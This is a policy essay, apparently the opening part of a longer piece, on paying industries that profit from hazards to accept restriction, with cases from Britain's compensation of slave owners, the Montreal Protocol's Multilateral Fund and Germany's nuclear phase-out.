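# Paying for consent to restriction: compensation in ozone, energy, fisheries and AI policy

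## Why those who profit from a hazard are sometimes paid to give it up

In the regulation of hazards, compensation is payment for losses that a restriction causes, whether the restriction is a ban, a cap or an early closing date. It usually goes to those who profit from the hazard, such as chemical factories, power companies and owners of fishing boats. A treaty fund helped developing countries give up the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, Germany paid utilities to close nuclear and coal plants, and fishing nations have paid owners to scrap their vessels. A government that wanted to slow the companies building the most capable AI models would have to decide whether to pay them too.

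### Two reasons to pay

One reason to pay those who profit from a hazard is that they can block its restriction. Small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have a little at stake, and Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2023), in *Buy-in for Buyouts*, give American coal as an example. By an estimate they cite, coal-fired power costs the United States $309 billion a year in healthcare, yet the industry has fought off every attempt to phase it out. Payment might persuade the industry to accept a phase-out. A side payment is anything of value given to a party so that it accepts an agreement it would otherwise refuse. A buyout is a payment to an owner to retire a vessel, licence, plant or machine for good, though Arel-Bundock and Pelc also use the word for any large public scheme that fully compensates a blocking group in return for its agreement.

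The other reason is that the loser has a legal or moral claim, whether or not it could have blocked the restriction. Legal claims can be enormous. Green's *It's Time To Target The Political Power Of Polluters* recounts that after Australia refused the mining magnate Clive Palmer licences for iron and coal, he sued for a total of roughly $400 billion in lost profits. When that failed, he moved assets to a Singapore firm he owned and tried again as a foreign investor before an international arbitration panel. Australia had already refused the licences, so paying Palmer would not have bought his consent.

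Moral claims to compensation tend to rest on history. Coal powered industrial growth for generations before anyone understood its health effects, and an owner who built a plant when the law encouraged it can fairly ask why they alone should bear the cost of a change in policy. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939), the British economist John Hicks recorded the standard reply that investors should have allowed for the risk. He thought this reply had some merit, but that anyone who always treated it as decisive would weaken the case for reform.

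The size of the payment also depends on which of the two reasons applies. Someone with a claim to compensation should be paid what they lose, while someone with a veto can get whatever they are able to extract.

### When a deal is possible

If a restriction would bring the public a gain worth 100 and cost one owner 30, the owner will accept any payment above 30, and the public still comes out ahead with any payment below 100. A payment of 50 leaves the owner 20 better off than before and the public 50 better off. In general, both sides prefer a deal to no deal when L < P < G, where L is the loser's loss, P is the payment and G is the winners' gain.

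Bargaining determines where in that range the payment falls, and so how the two sides divide the surplus of 70. The outcome depends on who can wait longer and who is better at hiding the sum they would settle for. If raising and handing over the money costs 10, the ceiling drops to 90. If the owner's loss were 120, no payment would work, because the restriction would destroy more value than it saved.

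Arel-Bundock and Pelc roughly estimated the cost of closing America's coal plants by scaling up what the Canadian province of Alberta paid its coal producers. Including an allowance for the railways that haul the coal, the total was about $80 billion, compared with $309 billion in health costs every year. This comparison makes the deal look better than it is, because replacement electricity also costs money and American owners might hold out for more than Alberta's did. Still, there seems to be a wide range of payments that would leave both the owners and the public better off.

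Such deals often fail because the gain is spread over many people. If a gain of 100 is split equally among a thousand people, each gains 0.1 and would need to contribute only 0.04 towards a payment of 40. But anyone who keeps the 0.04 still gets the full 0.1 if the restriction goes ahead, and leaves the fund only a thousandth short. Everyone can reason this way, so the fund stays nearly empty. Economists call this free-riding. Meanwhile the owner, who alone stands to lose 30, will spend up to 30 on lobbying against the restriction. The restriction fails because too few people contribute, even though it would bring a net gain of 70.

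American tax filing shows the same imbalance on a small scale. Arel-Bundock and Pelc cite an estimate that letting most people file automatically would save $2 billion a year, or about $6 per inhabitant. The tax-preparation industry spends over $30 million a year lobbying against the change.

A government can overcome free-riding by taxing the people who gain from a policy. In 1939 the British economist Nicholas Kaldor illustrated this with the repeal of the Corn Laws, the tariffs that had kept grain expensive in nineteenth-century Britain. The government could tax the people who now bought cheaper bread and pay the landowners who had lost from the repeal. No one has the power to tax countries, so a treaty fund depends on what states agree to contribute.

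Even governments that can tax may find compensation too expensive. In 1985 two US senators proposed ending support for farm commodities in exchange for transition payments, at an estimated $51 billion over three years. Republicans wanted the reform but rejected it as too expensive. The support programme continued, cost $25.8 billion in the first year alone, and soon cost more in total than ending it would have. Climate policy has a similar timing problem. Edenhofer and Genovese point out in *When and why compensation can unlock the green energy transition* that the public benefits lie in the future, while the costs are immediate and fall heavily on particular workers and firms.

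### Could pay, or does pay

Economists have two tests for whether a change makes society better off, and they differ on whether the losers must actually be compensated. A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If the public gains 100 from a restriction and the owner loses 30, the restriction passes this test when the public pays the owner 50, because both are then better off. It passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even without a payment, because that test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead.

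Kaldor thought that whether the landlords should actually be compensated was a political question on which economists had no special standing. Hicks agreed that compensation was not always due, but he observed that reformers usually won without paying, and that progress left behind "a roll of victims" long enough to discredit sound policy in general. He wanted economists to consider every reform together with some plan for compensation. According to Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), Pareto had taken a stricter view in 1894, arguing that compensation should count only if someone pays it.

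The looser test also has a logical flaw. When a change produces more of one good and less of another, both the change and its reversal can pass the test. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, traces this objection to a 1941 paper by Tibor Scitovsky.

Testing whether the public could, in theory, have paid a coal company is no use for getting past a veto, because that possibility does not stop the company from lobbying.

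### What to ask of any scheme

Five questions cover most of what matters in a payment scheme: who receives the money, what baseline the loss is measured against, how the price is set, who pays, and what the recipient must deliver before being paid.

Arel-Bundock and Pelc found that Americans of both parties much prefer paying individual workers to paying companies, but the companies may have the lobbyists. *“Social acceptability” via deservingness* (Edenhofer, 2025) describes a dilemma for pro-climate politicians when voters at large and committed climate supporters disagree about who deserves help.

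The baseline is what would have happened without the restriction, and it can greatly affect how much compensation is due. Suppose a plant makes a profit of 3 a year and its owner claims ten years of lost profit, or 30. If cheaper competitors would have forced the plant to close after four years anyway, the real loss is 12 and the other 18 is overcompensation, a payment above the recipient's actual loss. The owner knows more than the government about the plant's prospects and has a strong incentive to overstate them.

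The baseline also changes over time. Pelc (2025), in *Backward-Looking Reparations Versus Forward-Looking Buyouts*, argues that there is a "bittersweet spot" for paying off an industry, when public pressure is strong enough to make owners negotiate but not so strong that reform would pass without their agreement. Coal owners were under little pressure to negotiate a generation ago, when the industry was booming, and Pelc expects that a generation from now rich countries will have phased out coal even without a buyout.

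Compensation can be set by a formula, a court, a negotiation or a reverse auction, in which owners bid the payment they would accept and the lowest bids win. It may cover incremental cost, which is the difference between the cost of complying and the cost of carrying on as before, or forgone profit, which is what the owner would have earned without the restriction.

The simplest way to pay is a flat rate. After its 1988 free-trade agreement with the United States, Canada offered wine growers $8,100 an acre to pull up low-quality vines that trade barriers had protected. The owners of over 70% of British Columbia's vineyards accepted, and wine-grape acreage fell from 3,456 to 1,047 in a year. Growers who stood to lose less than the offer took it, some presumably at a large profit, and the most competitive stayed in business. That was the aim with vines, but when the payment is for giving up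 a hazard, the owners who refuse may be the ones running the biggest operations.

The money can come from taxpayers, customers or other countries. Norway and Germany, for example, finance payments for protecting the Brazilian Amazon. A government that pays before a plant closes may get nothing for its money, while an owner who closes first has to trust the government to pay. The prospect of payment can also attract new investment in the hazardous activity.

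### The objection that polluters should pay

Many people find such payments offensive. In Arel-Bundock and Pelc's surveys, opponents objected chiefly that the recipients did not deserve the money, and this objection outweighed the worry that paying one group would encourage others to hold out. Payment for a coal phase-out could still win majority support. The objectors' view has some support in international law. Under the polluter-pays principle, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, those responsible for pollution should bear the cost of managing it. On that view, the owner in the example should absorb the loss of 30 rather than receive a payment of 50.

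Pelc replies that refusing to pay also has victims. If a blocking group can keep a harm going for another twenty years, the people it hurts in those years also have a claim on the government's attention. He compares payment to the amnesties that sometimes end civil wars, where a country gives up some justice for the past in order to stop the killing. He adds that the worse the past conduct, the more a society gives up by condoning it, and that this loss should be counted. Budolfson (2021), in *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change*, applies the argument to nations. He argues that powerful nations will reject any climate regime that leaves their current citizens worse off, so compensating large emitters is unjust but also the best available response.

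This defence holds only if the industry can actually veto the restriction. Srivastav and Rafaty, in *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism*, count compensation, which they call "appeasement", as only one of five ways to deal with an industry that obstructs climate policy. If a cheaper way exists, the payment is a gift to the industry. Even where the veto is real, the argument justifies the payment only as the price of consent, not as something the industry deserves.

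### Britain's payment to slave owners

The abolition of slavery in most of Britain's colonies is the hardest test of the case for paying those who profit from a harm to give it up. The Act of 28 August 1833 freed more than 800,000 people and gave their owners £20 million. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes this payment as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. The campaign group Tax Justice Network (2020) puts the sum at 40% of the Treasury's annual income, or about 5% of GDP. The government borrowed £15 million from a syndicate led by Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore and issued the other £5 million as government stock. It later rolled the loan into an undated bond, which it redeemed on 1 February 2015, according to a Treasury reply to a freedom-of-information request, *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* (2020).

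The enslaved received no compensation. The Act also made them contribute to their former owners' compensation by working for them without wages, as "apprentices", for up to six more years, but the system ended after four.

Draper's *The Price of Emancipation* examines the records of more than 40,000 compensation awards to slave-owners and finds that ownership extended well beyond a few merchants in London, Liverpool and Bristol, into the rural gentry and polite urban society. One barrister, John Beckles Hyndman, collected over £40,000 for 791 enslaved people on two plantations. Draper writes that once the state had put a cash value on ownership, there was a "feeding frenzy" in which thousands of Britons came forward to assert it. The official allocation varied by colony and works out at about £31 per enslaved person in Mauritius and £21 in Barbados. Owners in Barbados and the Virgin Islands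 were paid later because their legislatures had been slow to ratify the Act.

The moral problem with compensating slave owners lies in the baseline used to measure their loss. Parliament compared their position with a future in which slavery stayed legal, and by that measure they lost something valuable. But if the baseline is what anyone could rightfully own, they lost nothing and owed a vast debt to the people they had held. Some objected to the bill even then, and a woodcut of the period showed John Bull, the stock figure of the British taxpayer, "gulled out of twenty millions".

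The £20 million that Britain granted slave owners in 1833 may have been necessary for abolition. Draper considers the payment central to the final dismantling of the slave system. Beauvois, in *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition*, reaches a similar view by comparing abolitions across the Americas, and notes that many members of the parliaments that decided the matter had a stake in the outcome. Owners in the American South were paid nothing when slavery ended there in 1865, but that took a civil war. Nobody can know what would have happened in Britain without the payment, but slave-ownership was so common among the people who governed the country that a bill offering owners nothing would probably have been delayed for years, leaving more than 800,000 people enslaved in the meantime.

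That is a serious defence of paying the owners. It does not justify leaving the freed people with nothing, since it is hard to see how any owner's consent could have depended on that.

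## The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries

The countries that receive money under the ozone treaty have a far better moral claim to it than Britain's slave owners had. Most had done little to damage the ozone layer, which screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, and rich countries were asking them to give up cheap, useful chemicals to protect it. The largest of them could also have undone the treaty by staying out. Rich countries therefore had both a moral and a practical reason to pay, and the fund they set up has been making grants since 1991.

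### Why China and India refused to sign

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans because they are non-toxic and barely react with other substances. This stability also lets them survive until they reach the stratosphere, where stronger sunlight breaks them into fragments that repeatedly destroy ozone. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited each member's production and consumption of some CFCs and of halons, which are used to extinguish fires. Later amendments added HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs and are less harmful to ozone. A 2016 amendment added HFCs, which had replaced HCFCs. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

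The 1987 text gave developing countries a ten-year grace period, during which they could use more of the chemicals than before, but it offered them no money. To qualify for the grace period, a country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms per head a year. Kelly (2004), in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, an evaluation for the World Bank, recounts that poor countries were dissatisfied with the original treaty, which had no mechanism for helping them comply.

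China had about 1.1 billion people at the time, so it could have used some 330,000 tonnes a year without exceeding the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person. India, with about 850 million, could have used another 255,000. Together that was roughly half of what the world consumed in the mid-1980s, so the ozone layer could have kept thinning even if rich countries had given up CFCs entirely.

Neither country signed. Tieszen (2010), in *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*, explains that both had large CFC industries, which most poor countries did not, and huge demand for products such as refrigerators. They argued that those who had caused most of the damage should do most to repair it, and that poverty and disease were more urgent for them than ozone. Chinese ministries agreed not to sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid.

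### The bargain of 1990

The treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund in London in June 1990. Under a rewritten Article 10, rich countries promised to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing countries. For a refrigerator factory, the incremental cost is the cost of switching to a new coolant less whatever the factory would have spent anyway. Because the costs had to be "agreed", a committee would decide which ones counted.

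In another clause, the members recognised that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations would depend on rich countries actually providing the finance and technology. If a developing country has done what it can but still falls short because the help was inadequate, it may notify the other members. The usual procedure for dealing with violations is then on hold while they decide what to do.

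China and India also bargained over the amount. According to Tieszen, they made ratification conditional on raising the fund's first budget from $160 million to $240 million, and they got the increase. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, still faced criticism at home for not winning more.

Early estimates of the aid needed were $1.4 billion for China and $1.964 billion for India. By July 2009 China had received $851 million, a third of the fund's money, although most of the work on HCFCs was still to come. Among the 25 countries that had received more than $10 million each, China accounted for 59% of the tonnage the fund had agreed to phase out, and India for 13%.

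China's $851 million works out at about $3.30 per kilogram, well below the average for other recipients. More than half of its tonnage was production, and closing a few big chemical plants costs less per kilogram than re-equipping many small workshops. Even so, the figure suggests that China's veto helped to create the fund and enlarge its first budget, but did not earn it a premium on each tonne later, when a formula set the price.

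### Who controls the money

An Executive Committee of 14 countries, seven rich and seven developing, runs the fund. China and the United States both had seats in 2025. The committee tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority within each group, so neither group can outvote the other. At the World Bank, by contrast, votes depend largely on shareholdings, so the countries that put in most of the money have most of the votes.

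Equal voting makes bargaining slow. When governments added HFCs to the treaty in 2016, they asked the committee to produce guidelines within two years on what the fund should pay for. Discussions began in 2017 and reached agreement only in December 2024 (Multilateral Fund, 2025). Even then, the committee put off until May 2025 the large question of the starting point from which to count each country's reductions.

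### How a factory gets its grant

Under these guidelines, a factory that uses HFCs is eligible only if it is in a developing country that has ratified the 2016 amendment and its equipment predates a cut-off. The cut-off is 1 January 2020 for countries whose HFC baseline years are 2020 to 2022, and 1 January 2024 for those whose baseline years are 2024 to 2026. It is meant to stop firms from building factories to collect grants for converting them. But governments agreed to restrict HFCs in October 2016, so a firm could keep adding capacity for more than three years afterwards, or more than seven in some countries, and still qualify.

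The fund does not pay for the share of a factory that belongs to owners in rich countries. To allow for this, the treaty's expert panel takes 15% off the figure for manufacturing when it estimates the fund's needs, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

The next step is to record the factory's baseline, meaning its machines, its products and how much HFC it uses. The grant covers the difference in cost between that factory and one that makes the same products with a less harmful chemical. An owner who installs a bigger or more modern production line pays for the improvement.

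Capital costs are one-off expenses, such as new machines for filling refrigerators with coolant. Many of the substitutes are flammable, so a factory may also need gas detectors and better ventilation. Operating costs are the extra expenses of running the converted line, such as more expensive parts. The fund covers these only for a limited time. It can also cover patents, royalties, technical advice and some research.

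The committee then applies a limit per kilogram of HFC eliminated. The limits below apply to factories that use more than 15 tonnes a year, or 20 tonnes for foam.

| Product | Limit on the grant, per kg of HFC | Operating costs normally allowed within it, per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Household refrigerators | $13.76 | $5.75 |
| Commercial refrigeration | $16.50 | $5.50 |
| Home air conditioners | $13.60 | $7.60 |
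| Commercial air conditioners | $15.00 | $7.90 |
| Polyurethane foam | $9.00 | $5.20 |

A hypothetical factory makes freezers for shops and uses 50 tonnes of HFC a year. The fund can pay at most $16.50 per kilogram, or $825,000. If the new equipment costs $480,000 and operating costs add the standard $5.50 per kilogram, or $275,000, the total is $755,000. That is $15.10 per kilogram, so the fund can pay all of it. If a company in a rich country owns a fifth of the factory, the grant falls by a fifth, to $604,000. If the equipment had cost $700,000 instead, the total would have been $975,000, and the owners would have had to pay the last $150,000 themselves.

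Small firms get more per kilogram because the cost of a machine does not fall in proportion to the size of the factory. For a freezer maker that uses 10 tonnes, the limit is 32% higher, at $21.78 per kilogram, or $217,800 in all. The committee keeps large companies from claiming this rate by excluding any refrigeration or air-conditioning manufacturer that makes more than 40,000 units a year and any firm in which a multinational has a stake.

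The limits guard against overcompensation by capping what an owner can gain from exaggerating the cost of conversion. But every applicant knows the limits, so an owner who could convert for $10 per kilogram may well submit a budget closer to $16.

A government applies on behalf of its factories by putting their conversions into a national plan. An implementing agency, usually the World Bank or one of three United Nations bodies, helps to prepare the plan and carry it out. Once the committee has approved the plan, the money comes in instalments, and a country must report on how it used the last instalment when it asks for the next. After a conversion, the owner must destroy or disable the old machines so that another workshop cannot buy them and keep using them as before.

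In countries with no factories to convert, most of the money goes on training repair technicians, buying their tools and teaching customs officers to spot illegal imports. This can be very expensive per kilogram of HFC cut. A country whose repair trade uses 10 tonnes of HFC a year qualifies for $135,000 to cut that by one tonne, or $135 per kilogram. A country that uses 350 tonnes gets $360,000 to cut 35 tonnes, or about $10 per kilogram, and most larger countries get no more than $5.10 per kilogram. None of the smallest countries could have wrecked the treaty by staying out. They get the money because they have a claim to help, and because a training course costs much the same however many refrigerators a country has.

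The fund can also pay a factory more than once. Many firms switched from CFCs or HCFCs to HFCs, some with the fund's money, before governments restricted HFCs as well. Under the new guidelines, these firms can receive a grant for another conversion. This is fair to owners who followed official advice, but it means the fund has sometimes paid to replace technology it had helped finance.

### Paying chemical plants to close

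The fund defines incremental cost most broadly when a plant that makes the chemicals has to shut. According to the Multilateral Fund's guidelines for HFCs, the eligible costs then include lost profit, compensation for displaced workers and the cost of dismantling the plant. Lost profit is normally distinct from the extra cost of complying, but the fund counts it as an incremental cost. An owner who has to leave the business wants compensation for its full value, while one who only has to replace some machines will accept the price of the replacements.

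The largest agreements to close CFC plants date from 1999. The committee promised China $150 million, and India $82 million, to end their production of CFCs by 2010. Each agreement set a production ceiling that fell every year, and the money came in annual instalments. Before the fund released an instalment, auditors visited the plants to check that output had stayed below the ceiling. They checked production records and how much carbon tetrachloride each plant had used, since CFCs are hard to make without buying large amounts of it. China closed almost all its CFC production in 2007 and India in 2008. In 2013 the committee agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end its production of HCFCs.

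The 1999 agreements provided for payment in annual instalments, which eased the problem of who has to go first. Neither side risked more than about a year's money or production cuts if the other failed to keep its commitments.

### What it has cost

Rich countries pledged $5.14 billion to the fund between 1991 and 2025. Over the same period, its committee approved $4.49 billion of spending, of which $3.90 billion has been paid out. These totals come from the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, which counts 10,584 projects in 144 countries up to June 2026, 86% of them complete. It reports the elimination of 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. Approved spending was therefore about $8.80 per weighted kilogram eliminated.

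The fund also puts the cost of preventing greenhouse gas emissions at seven cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. This figure depends on the baseline. It is consistent with an estimate that developing countries avoided 51.1 billion tonnes of emissions between 1995 and 2021. The same page of the fund's website gives a smaller figure, 2.2 billion tonnes, for the chemicals that these countries were using in their baseline years and have since phased out. Dividing the same spending by the smaller figure gives a cost of about $1.60 per tonne, which is still very low but more than twenty times as high.

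Rich countries refill the fund every three years. For 2024 to 2026 they agreed on just under $1 billion, the most ever. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the treaty's expert panel first estimated the fund would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027 to 2029, and later revised this to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments settled on $695 million after overnight talks. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, says that $360 million of this is new money and the other $335 million is carried over from earlier years.

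The secretariat calls the total adequate. According to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), many delegates thought it did not match what countries would need over the next three years. The total is just over half the panel's lowest estimate.

Donors had reasons to distrust the estimates. At the July talks covered by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Australia and the United States said that the previous round had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and the carry-over supports their claim. The panel also confirmed that it had measured the required cuts from each country's official baseline instead of its actual consumption. A country with a baseline of 100 tonnes, a target of 90 and actual consumption of 80 has already met its target, but the panel would still budget for a cut of 10 tonnes. Developing countries, including China and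 Indonesia, replied that their technical and financial needs were growing and that the fund should match what the panel had identified.

No one can force donors to pay what they have promised. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII*, a note on the fund's finances, reports that in the mid-1990s 12.3% of the contributions agreed for 1991 to 1993 had still not arrived. That is fairly little free-riding for a voluntary arrangement among governments, and it did not stop the fund from working. The risk is greater if the biggest donor, the United States, defaults. It was already providing about a quarter of the money in 1997, when GAO's *International Environment* (1997), a report by congressional auditors, put its expected payments at about $39 million a year. A quarter of the new contributions for 2027 to 2029 would be only $30 million a year, before allowing for three decades of inflation.

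Whether it will pay that much is uncertain. In 2025 the White House proposed to cancel American funding for the treaty, as part of a plan to take back $437 million that Congress had approved for international bodies. Schonhardt (2025), in *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol*, found that American business wanted the payments to continue, because countries often buy American equipment when they replace the old chemicals. A year later American delegates were still taking part in the fund's negotiations and arguing for smaller estimates.

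### Whether the money brought countries in

The order of events is the best evidence that the fund mattered. China and India refused to join the treaty without money, and joined after they got it. Tieszen cites Zhao and Ortolano, who call the fund the "dominant incentive" for China's ratification. Countries had to follow the treaty's procedures to remain eligible for grants, so the fund also gave them a reason to comply after joining.

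But China and India had reasons to join besides the grants. From the start the treaty banned trade in the controlled chemicals between members and non-members, and China stood to lose export markets for products that contained them. A trade ban reduces the amount that a holdout can demand. Suppose staying out of a treaty is worth 30 to a country because it can keep using cheap chemicals. If the ban costs it 18 in lost exports, staying out is worth only 12, and a payment of 13 is enough to get it to join.

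The trade ban was already in the 1987 text, and China and India still held out, so it was not enough by itself in the early years. But it would have become harder to bear, because each new member closed another market to countries outside the treaty. A country that could ignore the ban in 1990 might have found it ruinous by 2000. China and India would probably have joined eventually without the fund. But they were expanding their CFC industries, and a delay of several years could have meant many more factories to close and much more CFC in the air.

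Governments can also use the treaty's trade powers against members that break its rules. They first did so in November 2025, when they barred North Korea from trading HCFCs with other members.

Substitutes were also easier to adopt than industry had feared. Many manufacturers in rich countries changed over before their governments had signed the treaty, and some electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards more cheaply without CFCs. Tieszen notes that firms made profits from projects that the fund supported. If a conversion pays for itself, its incremental cost is zero or less, so some of these grants must have overcompensated the firms. The firms might still have needed help to convert. A small manufacturer in Nigeria or Indonesia, for example, might have lacked the cash for new machines or never have heard of the alternative.

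Experience with HFCs is also evidence against giving the fund all the credit. By July 2026, 19 developing countries had still not ratified the 2016 amendment, even though ratifying would have given them access to grants. In the countries that had ratified, progress began before much of the money arrived. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that HFC production and consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023 and that almost all members have met their first targets. The committee did not agree on its rules for factory conversions until December 2024, so conversion grants can explain little of a fall that began the year before. The plans it has approved so far, in 91 countries, total only $174.5 million.

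The evidence that the fund made a difference is therefore strongest for the early 1990s and for the two countries with the most CFC production. For many of the others, trade and cheaper substitutes might have been enough, though they would have worked more slowly.

### The return of CFC-11

The fund could pay to close known plants, but it could not stop anyone from building new ones. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that annual worldwide emissions of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter, or some 13,000 tonnes, since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. A year later Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and an international team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces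 of Shandong and Hebei.

The extra CFC-11 emissions from eastern China came to about 7,000 tonnes a year. That was about a twentieth of the total production of controlled chemicals that the fund had agreed to phase out in China by 2009. Illegal production was probably larger than these emissions, because much of the CFC-11 in foam stays trapped there for decades.

Foam makers had an obvious motive to use CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked well. The auditors were no obstacle, because their job had been to check registered plants during the closure programme, which was over by 2012. The fund had also paid its last instalment for closing China's CFC plants, so it had no payment left to withhold. MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations, noted in its 2020 assessment that the unexplained emissions and an illegal trade in ozone-depleting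 chemicals had made the fund's work harder.

China stepped up inspections and prosecutions after the discovery. By 2019 emissions from the region had dropped back to about their earlier level, and the worldwide total had fallen sharply. The closures had still removed far more CFC than the illegal plants put back. But finding the source of the gas had depended on a handful of air-monitoring stations that happened to be downwind.

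Governments now face a similar puzzle with HFC-23, because atmospheric measurements do not match the emissions that countries report. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22 and one of the most potent greenhouse gases, and factories once earned valuable carbon credits for destroying it. At the Kigali meeting in November 2026, governments encouraged one another to share data voluntarily and asked scientists for more analysis. They also discussed building monitoring stations in regions that have few, particularly the global South, but countries that might host them worried about legal liability and control of their data, and the meeting ended without a decision.

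## Germany's nuclear phase-out: compensation ordered by a court

In 2021, Germany agreed to pay four power companies about €2.43 billion for losses from its nuclear phase-out. Parliament had imposed closing dates on their nuclear plants in 2011, and eight reactors had lost the right to operate at once. The companies could not refuse these restrictions, whereas the countries paid by the ozone fund had been free to stay out of the treaty. Germany paid because the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled that some of the companies' losses required compensation, and in return the companies dropped their lawsuits.

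### Paying with time

A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998 and set out to end nuclear power. The plants' licences had no end date and carried strong legal guarantees. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*, the Greens threatened to cut the licences short without compensation unless the companies agreed to a phase-out timetable.

On 14 June 2000 Germany's federal government and the companies agreed on a limit to the electricity that each plant could still produce (Bundesregierung 2000). They assumed a standard life of 32 years for every plant and counted the years left from 1 January 2000. They then averaged the plant's five highest annual outputs between 1990 and 1999 and added 5.5%, mainly for technical improvements. Multiplying this figure by the years left gave the plant's remaining quantity of electricity.

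For example, a plant that started up on 1 January 1984 and averaged 10 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million megawatt-hours) a year in its five best years would have had 16 years left. Its assumed annual output was 5.5% above that average, or 10.55 TWh, so it could produce another 10.55 × 16 = 168.8 TWh. A table annexed to Bundesregierung (2000) lists the remaining volumes for the 19 operating plants, which total 2,516 TWh, or about 15 years of their combined output at the assumed rates.

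A limit on the quantity of electricity suited the owners better than a closing date because a plant kept its allowance while it stood idle for repairs, and an owner could transfer allowance from an old plant to a newer one that was cheaper to run. The government guaranteed that plants could operate undisturbed as long as they met safety rules, and promised not to single them out for taxes. Both sides expected that the agreement would not lead to compensation claims.

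The government had conceded two extra years of running time to get the deal, according to CBS News' *Germany To Nix Nukes*. When the companies signed the final version in 2001, RWE's chief executive, Dietmar Kuhnt, told Nuclear Engineering International that the industry aimed to use nuclear energy for as long as possible without political interference. Parliament enacted the agreement in 2002. The owners had exchanged an unlimited right to run their plants for a limited one that they thought they could rely on, and the government had paid them no money for their consent.

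RWE made a separate bargain over its plant at Mülheim-Kärlich, which had not run since 1988. The company dropped a lawsuit seeking damages from the state of Rhineland-Palatinate over the plant and withdrew its licence application. In exchange, it was allowed to generate 107.25 TWh at other plants. Two decades later, the government paid RWE €860 million for the part of this allowance that the company could not use.

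### The extension and its reversal

In the autumn of 2010 a new government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years by allowing each to generate an additional quantity of electricity. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck Japan and led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima. That summer the German parliament passed a law that cancelled the additional quantities and fixed closing dates for the first time, without offering the owners any payment. Eight of the country's 17 reactors had to close immediately, and the other nine in stages by the end of 2022.

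Cancelling the extension only returned the companies to the electricity allowances set in 2002. The closing dates did further damage, because any allowance a plant had not used by its date was lost unless another plant could use it. E.ON and EnBW had more than enough capacity in their remaining plants to use their allowances, but RWE and Vattenfall had too little. Vattenfall was in the worst position because its two main plants, Brunsbüttel and Krümmel, had stood idle for most of the time since 2007 and still had large allowances when the law closed them.

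### What the court protected

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, and companies that the German state controls cannot normally bring such challenges. The court let Vattenfall proceed because the company would otherwise have had no way to challenge an act of parliament in Germany.

The companies argued that Germany had expropriated them, which would have required compensation. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected this argument in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016). A state expropriates an owner only if it acquires the property or passes it to someone else, and Germany had done neither. It had only restricted what the owners could do with their plants. Such a restriction must still be proportionate, and a severe one may be proportionate only if the state compensates the owner.

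The largest loss by far was the 2010 extension, which the Federal Constitutional Court allowed parliament to cancel without compensation. According to the court's summary, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the companies had done nothing to earn the extra quantities and had not held them long enough to adapt to them. The judges also held that parliament could react to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger, because a change in the public's awareness of the risk can be reason enough when a technology is this hazardous.

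The 17 reactors could produce about 150 TWh in a good year, so 12 more years would have yielded about 1,800 TWh. At the price per megawatt-hour that the government later paid, that output would have been worth roughly €60 billion, before any discount for the decades the owners would have had to wait. The court excluded nearly all of this amount by measuring the loss against the law of 2002 instead of the law of 2010.

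The quantities allotted in 2002 had much stronger protection because the companies had received them as a form of compensation for giving up their unlimited licences. Parliament had also intended them as a reliable basis for planning. RWE and Vattenfall now stood to lose a substantial part of theirs, while their competitors would lose nothing, and the court found no good reason for the difference. The two companies could have tried to sell their surplus to competitors, but the court held that they should not have to depend on that.

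The court also required compensation for some investments. Between the parliamentary vote for the extension on 28 October 2010 and the government's moratorium of 16 March 2011, owners had spent money on their plants because they expected to run them for longer. Parliament had encouraged this spending and then reversed the extension within the same term.

The closing dates remained in force. Parliament had until 30 June 2018 to correct the law, either by letting some plants run longer or by paying the companies. Clean Energy Wire (2016), a news service, quoted one early reaction that the companies' demands for billions were finished.

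### Why the 2018 law failed

In 2018 parliament chose to pass an amendment promising RWE and Vattenfall compensation for any electricity they had been unable to use by the end of 2022. The expected cost was up to €1 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. Vattenfall and its Krümmel and Brunsbüttel subsidiaries went back to court and won in September 2020.

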